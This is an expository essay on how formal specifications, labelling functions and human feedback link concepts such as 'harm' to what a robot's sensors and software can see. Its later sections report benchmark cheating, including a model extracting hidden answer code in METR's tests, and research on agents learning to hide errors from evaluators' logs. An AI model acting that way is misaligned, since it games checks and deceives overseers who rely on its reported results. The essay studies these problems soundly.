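Confusing a term with a convenient signal can have serious consequences. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was connected to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it did not show the valve's position. Jackson thinks the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy. The robot's penalty for readings above 50 newtons makes the same mistake easy.

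### Four variables and an ambiguous image

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, give a more detailed account of the boundary between the machine and its environment. They use four groups of variables, each recorded over time: monitored quantities m, which the system should measure, controlled quantities c, which it should influence, the contents i of the computer's input registers, and the contents o of its output registers. Five relations connect them. IN describes which inputs the sensors can deliver for given monitored quantities, SOF is the behaviour of the software, and OUT describes what the output devices do. NAT contains the combinations of m and c that nature allows, and REQ contains those that the customer accepts. The software is acceptable if, for all m, i, o and c,

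IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

IN is a relation because sensors are imprecise, so the same temperature can produce slightly different readings. Different conditions can also produce the same reading, as with the person on the sofa. Suppose REQ requires the robot to call an ambulance if the person is unconscious and forbids it to call one if the person is asleep. IN links both cases to the same image. Any response to that image violates REQ in one of the two cases, so no acceptable software exists. If the residents will accept false alarms, REQ can allow a call in both cases, and software that always calls in response to that image becomes acceptable.

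This conclusion holds however well the robot is trained. Jackson describes a similar problem with lifts. A customer might want the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. A conventional lift's sensors cannot identify passengers, so no program can meet this requirement, and the customer has to change the equipment.

Parnas and Madey allow monitored quantities that aren't physical, such as the number of people assigned to a task and even a user's wishes, so harm could be one of the variables. But someone would have to define carefully what the variable stands for, and to write IN, they would have to know which images each kind of harm can produce. Parnas and Madey accept that such definitions need natural language, but inside the software, up to the registers, they use abstraction functions and the same commuting squares as Hoare.

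### Smith's argument about models

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thought that calling programs "correct" concealed this change of method. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were approaching. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

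A correctness proof would probably not have prevented the alarm. Smith explains that programmers form a model of the world, which leaves some things out, and then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof compares the program with the specification, so it can succeed even if the model, and therefore the specification, doesn't contain a moon. Smith therefore suggests calling the result "relative consistency" and adds that there is no theory of how a model relates to the world.

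Smith gives an example of a specification that misses its purpose. A program should split a number C into two factors A and B, but the specification requires only that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The programmer notices the mistake at once, because the output is a pair of numbers and they know which pairs they want. A mistake in a specification of harm might not be noticed until somebody gets hurt.

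Training in simulation does not solve this problem either. If the developers train the robot in a simulated kitchen, they can give every simulated person a variable called "harmed" and read its value exactly. They wrote the variable and the rules for changing it, so the abstraction function is as simple as the one for playing cards. But Smith's point applies here too, because a simulation tests how a program relates to the model, not how the model relates to real kitchens.

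Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that Smith claims too much. He argues that people must have some access to the world more direct than models, because otherwise they could never tell whether a model resembled it. He also points out that some systems have purely mathematical requirements, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, and that engineers can prove these systems correct apart from hardware faults. The first objection partly applies to harm, since a parent can see that a child's hand is burned without consulting a formal model. But the robot's developers need a function that covers all cases, and direct access gives them only judgements about individual ones. The second objection doesn't help them, because their requirement isn't mathematical. Ladkin agrees with Smith that requirements are the weak point.

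### Why safety-critical software works anyway

One could object that the same argument would count against the software in lifts and aircraft, whose requirements also concern the physical world. Nobody has proved the designations in those requirements correct, yet people use lifts every day. So perhaps developers can also accept an informal link between harm and the robot's sensors.

The objection is right that an informal link need not be fatal, but engineers keep the informal part small. The lift's requirement specifies the car's position in inches, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Engineers also know how far off the sensor can be. If it came on up to half an inch late, the car would stop up to a quarter of an inch above the floor instead of a quarter of an inch below, and they could decide whether that was acceptable. The robot's force sensor also has a known tolerance, but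 only for its measurement of force in newtons. No data sheet shows how closely 50 newtons corresponds to harm, and the sensor provides no information about humiliation.

Expert review is also harder to transfer. Jackson recommends that engineers discuss their assumptions about the environment with people who know it well. In the purse project, external evaluators checked about 200 pages of proofs, and the team put an English explanation beside each theorem so that the evaluators could follow it. Doctors could similarly review a list of injuries for the robot's developers, but no profession has experience judging whether a vector of 4,096 activations represents a frightened child.

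Ladkin describes two ways for a specification to isolate uncertain parts of a system. It can state that either the system does P or the hardware has failed, so that a broken circuit board doesn't refute the proof. It can also make its guarantee conditional on pilots following their manual. Ladkin knows of no comparable clause for a mistaken requirement. The clause "either the robot does what we wrote or we wrote the wrong thing" would be true of any robot that met its written requirements, so it would not protect anyone if those requirements were wrong.

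Engineers also rely on experience. Smith notes that people usually accept programs because they have worked reasonably well in their intended setting for some time, and that this requires room for failure. The people who dismissed the missile warning provided that room. A household robot could build up a similar record for common tasks, but the record would be weaker evidence about rare situations or harms that take years to appear.

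When something is difficult to measure, engineers can sometimes change the environment. A factory can put a robot arm in a cage and cut the power whenever the gate opens. "Nobody is in the cage while the arm moves" is a good substitute for "the arm doesn't crush anyone", and a switch on the gate can check it. One proposal for AI systems goes further and leaves people out of the top-level specification. But a household robot has to work among people to be useful. The success of safety-critical software therefore gives developers a reason to replace parts of the concept of harm with measurable conditions where they can, but it is weak evidence that they can replace the whole concept.

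### An argument against any formal value-object

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no method of optimising an AI system towards a formal value-object can by itself produce robust alignment, even in principle and however good the specification. Such value-objects include reward functions, sets of written principles and learned models of preferences. Alignment is robust if the system keeps the same normative commitments as it becomes more capable, meets new situations and gains access to tools. The argument is philosophical and has three premises.

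One premise of Spizzirri's argument is Hume's view that facts alone do not entail what ought to be the case. A record that someone preferred one answer to another doesn't show whether they did so out of conviction, on a whim or because they misunderstood the question, and Spizzirri holds that more records of the same kind cannot settle this. The second premise is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function would misrepresent them because it puts every outcome on one scale. The third is that a fixed encoding of values goes out of date because the AI system itself changes the world. Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies depend on one another. For example, one could weight conflicting values, but facts about behaviour do not determine what the weights ought to be.

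Berlin's view, if correct, is a problem for reward functions but not for an abstraction function. Suppose a robot locks the front door at night so that Ana, who has dementia, can't wander into traffic. An abstraction function could record both that Ana is safer and that she is less free, without ranking the two. Someone would still have to decide whether the robot should lock the door, and Spizzirri's argument is about that decision.

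Hume's point also leaves much of the relation unchanged, because whether Ana has burned her hand is a different question from whether the robot ought to have prevented it. His point matters more when calling something harm already involves a moral judgement, as with a joke that one relative finds cruel and another finds funny. The ambiguity of recorded choices makes the relation harder to work out from feedback in practice, but it doesn't show that no relation exists.

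The premise about change comes closest to the missing relation. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get a user's consent, defined as explicit approval, before taking important actions. The assistant gradually gains the user's trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and the user begins to approve things they would otherwise have refused. In Jackson's terms, the designation "the user has explicitly approved the action" was good enough at first but later was not. When a system changes its users, it is hard to choose a designation that will stay good enough for as long as the system is in use.

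Spizzirri's conclusion that the concept of consent has split in two is less convincing. People distinguished free agreement from manipulated agreement long before AI assistants existed. On that reading, explicit approval was always a rough substitute for consent, and the assistant merely exposed the difference. The developers would then need a better relation for the old concept and would have to keep revising it. Spizzirri objects that continual updating only produces a "moving trap". But programmers also have to revise an abstraction function whenever they change a data structure, and that doesn't make the function impossible. It does mean that a proof covers only the version it was written for.

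Spizzirri grants that current methods have great practical value under conditions like those in training. Spizzirri's alternative is to create conditions in which an AI system develops values through interaction, somewhat as children do. But Spizzirri accepts that developers would still have to specify criteria for success, and that checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be at least as hard as before. If one criterion was that the robot should not harm people, the developers would again have to say which states of the household count as harm.

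## Hand-written links from concepts to environment states

In one branch of reinforcement learning, developers specify which environment states fall under a concept by writing a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of named propositions that are true in it. They then state the task in terms of those propositions. L has the form of an abstraction function, with sets of propositions as the abstract states.

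### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a vase in the middle cell. The vase breaks if the robot enters that cell, and the robot can sweep up the pieces afterwards. An environment state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase (whole, in pieces or swept away), so there are at most 75 states. The only proposition is "broken", and L takes one line:

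L(s) = {broken} if the vase is in pieces in s, and L(s) = ∅ otherwise.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual route from a rule to a trained policy. The developers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. "Never break the vase" becomes

□¬broken

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". They then translate the formula into an automaton, a device with a few states of its own that moves between them as it reads labels. This one needs only two states. It starts in "kept" and moves to "violated" as soon as a label contains "broken", and no label leads back.

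Next, the developers assign a reward of 1 to each step that leaves the automaton in "kept" and 0 to each step that leaves it in "violated". An automaton with rewards on its transitions is called a reward machine. If the robot breaks the vase on its third move and sweeps up on its fourth, the labels are ∅, ∅, {broken}, ∅ and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. If the reward depended only on the vase's condition at that moment, it would return to 1 after the robot swept up.

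Finally, the training process treats each pair of an environment state and an automaton state as a single state. There are at most 150 such pairs, and the reward for a step depends only on the pairs before and after it, so a standard algorithm such as Q-learning can learn a policy.

The word "broken" is linked to the grid only through L, and the construction puts no condition on L. If the programmer had typed the wrong cell's coordinates, so that L checked for pieces where there was never a vase, the formula, the automaton and the rewards would stay the same. The robot would still earn full reward if it walked through the vase. The operation condition from refinement proofs can't catch this mistake, because the abstract side here is a list of names without operations.

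### Which transformations preserve the guarantee

Even with a correct L, translating the formula into rewards can go wrong. Alur and colleagues say that a translation preserves optimality if every policy that is best for the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. This has to hold for all transition probabilities, because the learning algorithm doesn't know them in advance.

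Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so training can favour behaviour that will eventually violate a rule such as "never break the vase". Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so a reward counts 1% less for each step of delay, and a vase that never breaks is worth 100 points in total. The robot can carry the vase to a cupboard, with a 1% chance of breaking it immediately, after which an unbroken vase is safe forever. Or it can leave the vase on a wobbly shelf, where it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking at every step. The cupboard earns 99 points on average and the shelf about 99.9, so training favours the shelf, even though the vase is certain to break there eventually and has a 99% chance of never breaking if the robot chooses the cupboard.

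A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example but not the method, because for some environments no reward machine with discounted rewards preserves optimality under all transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove this for rules of the form "eventually reach the goal" and note that the proof also applies to safety rules such as the one about the vase.

If training maximises the long-run average reward instead, the reward machine for the vase works. The average tends to 1 if the vase never breaks and to 0 if it does, so its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the rule. Average reward fails for rules such as "water the plants again and again, forever". A policy that is certain to keep watering them, but only rarely, satisfies this rule, yet it can have a lower average than a policy that waters often and sometimes gets stuck. Some reductions for such rules use an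 adjustable parameter and work if it is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

Alur and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can learn safety rules with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Such a guarantee limits how many times the algorithm will propose a clearly suboptimal policy, and the limit must not depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose two homes have two shelves each. In one home, the left shelf never drops the vase and the right shelf drops it with probability one in a million per step. In the other home, the shelves are reversed, so the right policy for the first home is certain to break the vase eventually. But in 1,000 steps of practice, the two homes will look identical about 99.9% of the time. For any longer practice period, a small enough drop probability makes them just as hard to tell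 apart.

All these results take L as given. Alur and colleagues assume that the simulator provides L, and they use it as an input to their translations. To study the effect of small errors in the learner's model of the environment, they vary the transition probabilities but require the model and the environment to have identical labelling functions. In a real home, the robot would have to replace L with something like a camera and a classifier that detects broken pieces. The positive result about averages would still apply, but to the classifier's output. The best policy would be the one most likely never to trigger the classifier, and that policy might push the vase behind the sofa.

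### What noise does to a rule that says "never"

A rule with "never" in it is unusually sensitive to false alarms, because a single one puts the automaton in "violated" for good. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports "broken" in 1% of the steps in which the vase is fine, independently at each step. A harmless episode of 100 steps then gets through without an alarm with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 37%. The probability of at least one false alarm is

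1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A robot that never touched the vase would lose reward in nearly two episodes out of three. The classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps to flag only 1% of harmless episodes.

A single alarm is also weaker evidence than the classifier's accuracy suggests. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and stays silent in 99% of the other cells. When it fires, there is only a 65% chance that the cell has a coffee machine, because on a tour of all 108 cells it would fire correctly about twice and wrongly about once. Broken vases are rarer in an office than coffee machines. If the vase were broken in one step out of 1,000, an alarm from an equally accurate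 sensor would be right only 9% of the time.

If errors at different steps are independent, the developers can cut the share of harmless episodes with a false violation from 63% to just under 1% by letting the automaton change state only after two alarms in a row.

But real errors are often not independent. Suppose 1% of homes have a patterned rug that the classifier mistakes for broken pieces whenever it is in view, and the classifier makes no other mistakes. The error rate per step still averages 1%, but all the false alarms occur in homes with the rug. The classifier therefore flags only 1% of harmless episodes, and waiting for a second alarm doesn't lower that rate.

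*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an agent should act when it has a reward machine but only an unreliable estimate of the labels. In the simplest example, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot estimates that one cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there twice and treats the two estimates as independent, its estimated probability of having found gold rises to 51%, and further digging pushes it towards 100%. The correct probability stays at 30%, because digging in the same cell again doesn't change whether it contains gold.

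The same error also affected a simulated cleaning robot that had to make sure three chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot could see the state of the kitchen only from inside. Under the independence assumption, every step outside the kitchen counted as a new one-in-three chance that each chore was done, so after ten steps the estimated probability for each was above 98%. The trained robot wandered around outside and never did the chores.

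A cruder method, which picks the likelier label, worked well in the kitchen but failed at a traffic light. After training, the simulated car often reversed through the junction, so its only camera, which faced forward, could not see the colour of the light. Because the light was red less than half the time, the method always labelled the car as not having run a red light in these cases.

Li and colleagues' best method trains a network to predict the state of the reward machine directly from the whole history of observations, so the network can learn that repeated estimates are related. In all the environments they tried, including two gridworlds observed as images, an agent using this method learned about as fast and scored about as well as one with access to the true L. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress.

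Li and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose model could supply the labels without special training. They gave GPT-4o pictures of the traffic-light world and asked it for the colour of the car's cell. It did nearly as well as a classifier trained on correct labels. This is encouraging for words such as "red", which people apply to pictures with little disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about "harm", because a picture may not be enough to decide whether the word applies.

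### Where the correct labels come from

The correct labels came from the simulator. To train the classifiers, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes in each of the larger environments, up to 3.7 million steps, and labelled them with the true L. The agent also received rewards based on the true L during training. The trained agent can act without L, but someone had to write L to train it. Li and colleagues say future work should remove the need for correct rewards, and they warn that some transitions of a reward machine may be too rare to learn from. A vase breaking is probably one such transition.

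They also prove that access to L makes no difference to the best policy if the agent observes the full environment state, because it can work out the labels itself. If the agent's observation doesn't determine the full state, as with the person on the sofa in Parnas and Madey's four-variable model, access to L can help.

Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. An earlier version, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), worked only in environments with discrete states, and the new one also handles continuous states. The method starts with a probability for every proposition at every step of an episode. It samples several sequences of true-or-false labels from these probabilities, then searches for a small automaton that correctly sorts the sequences into successes, failures and unfinished attempts. The automaton can leave a doubtful sequence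 unexplained, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In their tests, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than recurrent neural networks.

With enough episodes, such a method might discover the rule about the vase without anyone writing □¬broken, but it could not discover what "broken" refers to. The list of propositions is fixed from the start, and the developers need to know how often each sensor is right to compute the probabilities, so somebody must have compared each sensor with the truth.

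Parac and colleagues also assume that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. They consider this reasonable if, for example, a human supervisor can judge the outcome accurately. In data refinement terms, the supervisor provides the finalisation, an agreed result that the method can use to correct its noisy labels. The assumption is fair for the coffee task, but when the concept is harm, the supervisor may be mistaken about what happened.

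### When "task done" is the wrong label

Such problems also occur in software, even though the environment consists of files, a computer can inspect every one of them, and "the task is done correctly" is a much narrower concept than harm. In two cases from 2026, experts got this label wrong or were unable to settle it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source project. After the model changes the code, hidden tests check whether it has succeeded. The tests are a labelling function that assigns "done" to a state of the code if and only if all of them pass. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem to filter out bad tests.

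OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

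The 138 problems were selected because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, which made problems with broken tests more likely to be included. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed. But the errors are concentrated in the hard problems, which matter most because they separate the best models from each other.

A model can also satisfy a wrong label for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about this parameter from a later version of the software. The label "done" therefore depended partly on what the model had seen in training.

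OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the 4.1% found by an automated review.

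The other case concerns the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR uses for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

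If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR leaves out the attempts with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The three figures differ only in how the same behaviour is labelled. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement.

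Better tests of the finished work would not fully solve this problem. An answer the model worked out and the same answer copied from a hidden file can leave identical results, so a function of the final state cannot distinguish them. As with the swept-up vase, the label has to depend on the events that led to the final state, and METR has to detect the cheating before it can decide how to score it.

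### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches to AI safety centred on explicit specifications. Each approach combines a mathematical world-model, a safety specification that describes the acceptable effects of the AI system on its surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world-model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to do so.

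The specification uses the vocabulary of the world-model, so a rule about vases needs a world-model that includes vases. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world-model to be detailed enough to express whatever the specification mentions. For harm, they say, this may include things nobody observes directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

The source of the world-model determines whether the vocabulary is available. If engineers write the model by hand, they choose the variables and know what each is supposed to mean. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that writing one by hand is feasible for a system that deals with people or the economy, so they also consider learned models, including programs that language models write and people could read and check. A trained black-box simulator is at the lower end of their scale, and it might not contain a variable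 for vases.

A world-model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is near the upper end. Dalrymple and colleagues define this through a relation between physical states and the states of the world-model. Their condition has the same form as the operation condition for an upwards simulation, with probabilities added. It would ensure that the world-model changes over time as the physical world allows. But, as with the swapped suits of the playing cards, it would not show that the variable "harmed" stood for harm.

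Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. Level 4 combines a top-level logical formula with neural networks that supply "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". These networks act as a learned labelling function, so they have the same problems that Li and colleagues found. The proof would treat the network's output as the meaning of "harm", so it would not cover the network's false alarms and misses.

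The paper gives a simple bound that accounts for errors in the world-model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 37%, the same figure as for the vase. The bound is useful only if somebody can justify a very small ε. It also doesn't cover specifications that miss what people meant, even if the world-model predicts perfectly whether they are satisfied.

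Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They call harm a vague predicate and note that a measurable substitute may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem isn't specific to theirs. That comparison is fair, and it also helps that people can inspect an explicit specification, which is how engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. But finding those faults took several rounds of expert review, even though the tests covered small, well-defined programming tasks.

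The proposal is most convincing where the specification needs few human concepts. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Another is translating a program into a different programming language, where the specification requires both programs to behave the same way. The specification then relates two programs with comparable outputs, as in ordinary data refinement.

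Another of the paper's examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The outline of its world-model lists home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot. Someone would still have to add people who can get hurt to the world-model, and then write the labelling function for harm.

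## Inferring the link from human feedback on observations

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots with feedback from evaluators, who compared pairs of short video clips. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach one robot to do a backflip. But a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, and the evaluators, who saw only the video, took this for a grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

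Nobody had written a labelling function for "grasped", so the evaluators' judgements took its place. Because they were judging videos, the learned reward reflected what they believed had happened. The white lines were enough because somebody noticed the trick and because a view from another angle shows whether a hand is holding a ball, a check that isn't available for many kinds of harm.

### Features, beliefs and ratings

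*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines what developers could infer from feedback if they knew what the evaluator believed. If an evaluator praises the hand because they believe it has grasped the ball, the praise is evidence that they like grasping, but not that they like the hand hovering in front of the camera.

A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of environment states and actions, and an observation o is what the evaluator receives, such as a video. The evaluator cares about a finite list of features, for example "ball grasped" or "vase broken". The function λ maps each trajectory to a vector λ(ξ) that records how strongly each feature is present. Lang and Forré call this function the human's ontology, using the word more narrowly than usual. In data refinement terms, λ is an abstraction function, and the vectors of feature strengths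 are the abstract states.

The evaluator may be unable to compute λ(ξ). Sometimes the observation leaves out the relevant facts, but even full access may not be enough. Someone can read every line of an attempted proof and still not know whether it is correct. A second function ε therefore records how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present after seeing o. Finally, a list of weights r, the reward object, describes how much the evaluator likes or dislikes each feature. The true value of a trajectory and the evaluator's rating of an observation are then

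G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · r

G_O(o) = ε(o) · r

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the results. The same weights appear in both lines, so developers can try to work out r from the ratings and then use it to value trajectories that nobody has rated.

Let Λ be the linear function that turns a list of weights into the values of all trajectories, and let E be the linear function that turns the same list into the ratings of all observations. The developers may know something about the weights in advance, so they consider only reward objects in a space V. The features, Λ, E and V together make up a human belief model.

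Suppose the developers know Λ, E, V and every rating. Two reward objects r and r′ fit the same ratings exactly when E(r′ − r) = 0, which means that their difference lies in the kernel of E, written ker E. The values they assign to trajectories then differ by Λ(r′ − r). So the ambiguity that remains after all the feedback is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

If this set contains only zero, Lang and Forré call the belief model complete, and the ratings determine the value of every trajectory. They prove that a model is complete if the feature strengths of each trajectory are a linear combination of the evaluator's beliefs ε(o). The evaluator can therefore be wrong about some observations, as long as their beliefs across all observations include enough different combinations of features.

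### Stories and code

In the simplest of Lang and Forré's examples, the developers want to generate stories for a child called Alice. They know that four features matter to children, and Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
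| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Three copies of story 2 have a total strength of 3 for both non-linear plot and moral lessons. Subtracting story 4 leaves one unit of moral lessons, so the weight of moral lessons is 3 × 1 − 4 = −1. Each of the first three stories contains one other feature, and subtracting −1 from their ratings gives the weights of those features, which are −2, 2 and 1. Alice's weights are therefore (−2, 2, 1, −1). She likes non-linear plots and scary stories, and dislikes moral lessons and especially rule-breaking.

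Prior knowledge can replace a rating. Without story 3, the remaining ratings would not determine the weight of scariness. But if the developers know that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, V contains only reward objects in which one of these weights is the negative of the other, and the weight of scariness must again be 1.

The example assumes that Alice gives each story a number. If she only chose between pairs of stories, the usual preference formula would reveal only the differences between her ratings. Adding 1 to all her ratings leaves these differences unchanged but changes the weights to (−3, 1, 0, 1), so moral lessons now count in a story's favour. Lang and Forré show that a constant shift is harmless if the feature strengths add up to the same total in every trajectory and every observation. The totals in the table are 2, 2, 2 and 5, so the example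 doesn't meet this condition.

In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. The features are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity, in that order. The evaluator believes their strengths in the four pieces are (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The last piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so its true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the weight on the vulnerability feature has no effect on any rating.

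If the true weights are (−10, −2, 1, 3), the ratings are 1, 4, 0 and 3, but the weights (10, −2, 1, 3) produce the same ratings. A reward function that gives ten points for each vulnerability therefore fits the feedback perfectly, and repeatedly collecting the same ratings from the same person would not change this.

One more piece of code removes the ambiguity if the evaluator recognises its vulnerability. The evaluator's belief is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the rating is −7. Validity contributes 3, so the vulnerability must contribute −10. The evaluator still gives 3 points to the piece with the overlooked vulnerability, but developers who know about this mistake can infer the correct weights.

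Such mistakes are realistic. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and another in which developers skipped critical review and considered AI-generated code safer than human-written code.

### What the inference takes for granted

The developers could correct for the overlooked vulnerability only because they knew that the code contained one and that the evaluator had missed it. The first fact belongs to Λ and the second to E. For harm, Λ would have to specify which trajectories contain harm, and E would have to specify what evaluators take for harm. The inference therefore assumes both the missing relation and a second relation that describes people's mistakes about it, and uses feedback to infer the weights.

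Ordinary training with human feedback fits the reward model to the outputs as if the evaluator had noticed everything in them, instead of modeling the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a reward model represents all four code features correctly. The piece with the overlooked vulnerability has the strengths (1, 0, 0, 1) and a rating of 3, and validity already accounts for all 3 points, so vulnerabilities get a weight of 0. If the developers add the piece in which the evaluator spots the vulnerability, the training data contain two pieces with identical strengths but ratings of 3 and −7. A least-squares fit would predict a rating of −2 for both, which makes the penalty for a vulnerability 5 points instead of 10.

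An earlier paper by Lang and others, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), shows how an agent can learn to exploit this mismatch. In its examples, an agent works in a computer terminal and the evaluator sees only a log file. If the evaluator thinks it unlikely that the agent hides errors, training favours a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the evaluator is too suspicious, a short log looks like a failure, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. The paper calls the first outcome deception and the second overjustification.

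A belief model can also fit the feedback perfectly and still be useless. Lang and Forré describe a trivial model whose only feature is "goodness". Its ontology measures how much goodness each trajectory contains, its belief function measures how much the evaluator sees in each observation, and the weight is 1. This model can represent any evaluator, but to write down its ontology, the developers would already need to know the value of every trajectory, which is what they wanted to find out. Lang and Forré therefore want features for which the belief model is easier to know than the values themselves. This seems plausible for "vulnerability", since security experts can often agree on whether code has one, but it is less clear for "harm", which may be almost as hard to specify as goodness.

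### Covering an unknown belief model

Lang and Forré accept that nobody knows a real evaluator's belief model exactly, so they look for a substitute model that covers it. One belief model covers another if, for every reward object in the second, the first has a reward object that gives the same values to all trajectories and the same ratings to all observations. They prove that if the covering model is complete, any of its reward objects that fits the evaluator's ratings also gives the correct values, even though the developers never learn the evaluator's own features.

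They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. Pressing earns a point only when the hand is over the button. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can tell which column the hand is in but not which row. The hand and button start in diagonally opposite cells, and the hand has three moves. In one video, nothing visibly changes at first, then the hand moves into the button's column, and then it presses.

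Three first moves would have left the view unchanged. Two of them push the hand against a wall, and the third moves it into the button's row. An evaluator who considers the three moves equally likely believes with probability 1/3 that the hand pressed the button, so they rate the video 1/3. Two other videos, both rated 0, show that presses elsewhere are worth 0. Pressing over the button must therefore be worth 1, although the evaluator has never been sure of seeing it.

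The evaluator in this example doesn't care about the grid's orientation. The developers can use a more detailed model that distinguishes all positions, as long as V contains only reward functions that treat rotated and mirrored positions alike. This model covers the evaluator's and is complete. Without the restriction on V, the ambiguity returns. A reward function could add a point for a press beside the button in the top row and subtract one for the same press in the bottom row, and no rating would change, because the evaluator can't distinguish the two rows. So a larger model is more likely to cover the evaluator's but can leave more ambiguity.

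A covering model exists whenever there is a suitable linear ontology translation. Write λ̂ and ε̂ for the ontology and the belief function of the developers' model. The translation Ψ is a linear function from their features to the evaluator's, with

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

for every trajectory and every observation. The first equation requires the developers' model to contain the evaluator's concepts, and the second requires it to reproduce the evaluator's beliefs, including the false ones.

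Lang and Forré propose to build such a model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Its activations for a trajectory would serve as λ̂(ξ), and an adapted version's activations for an observation as ε̂(o). The developers would fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum of ε̂(o) predicts the evaluator's ratings, then apply the same weights to λ̂(ξ).

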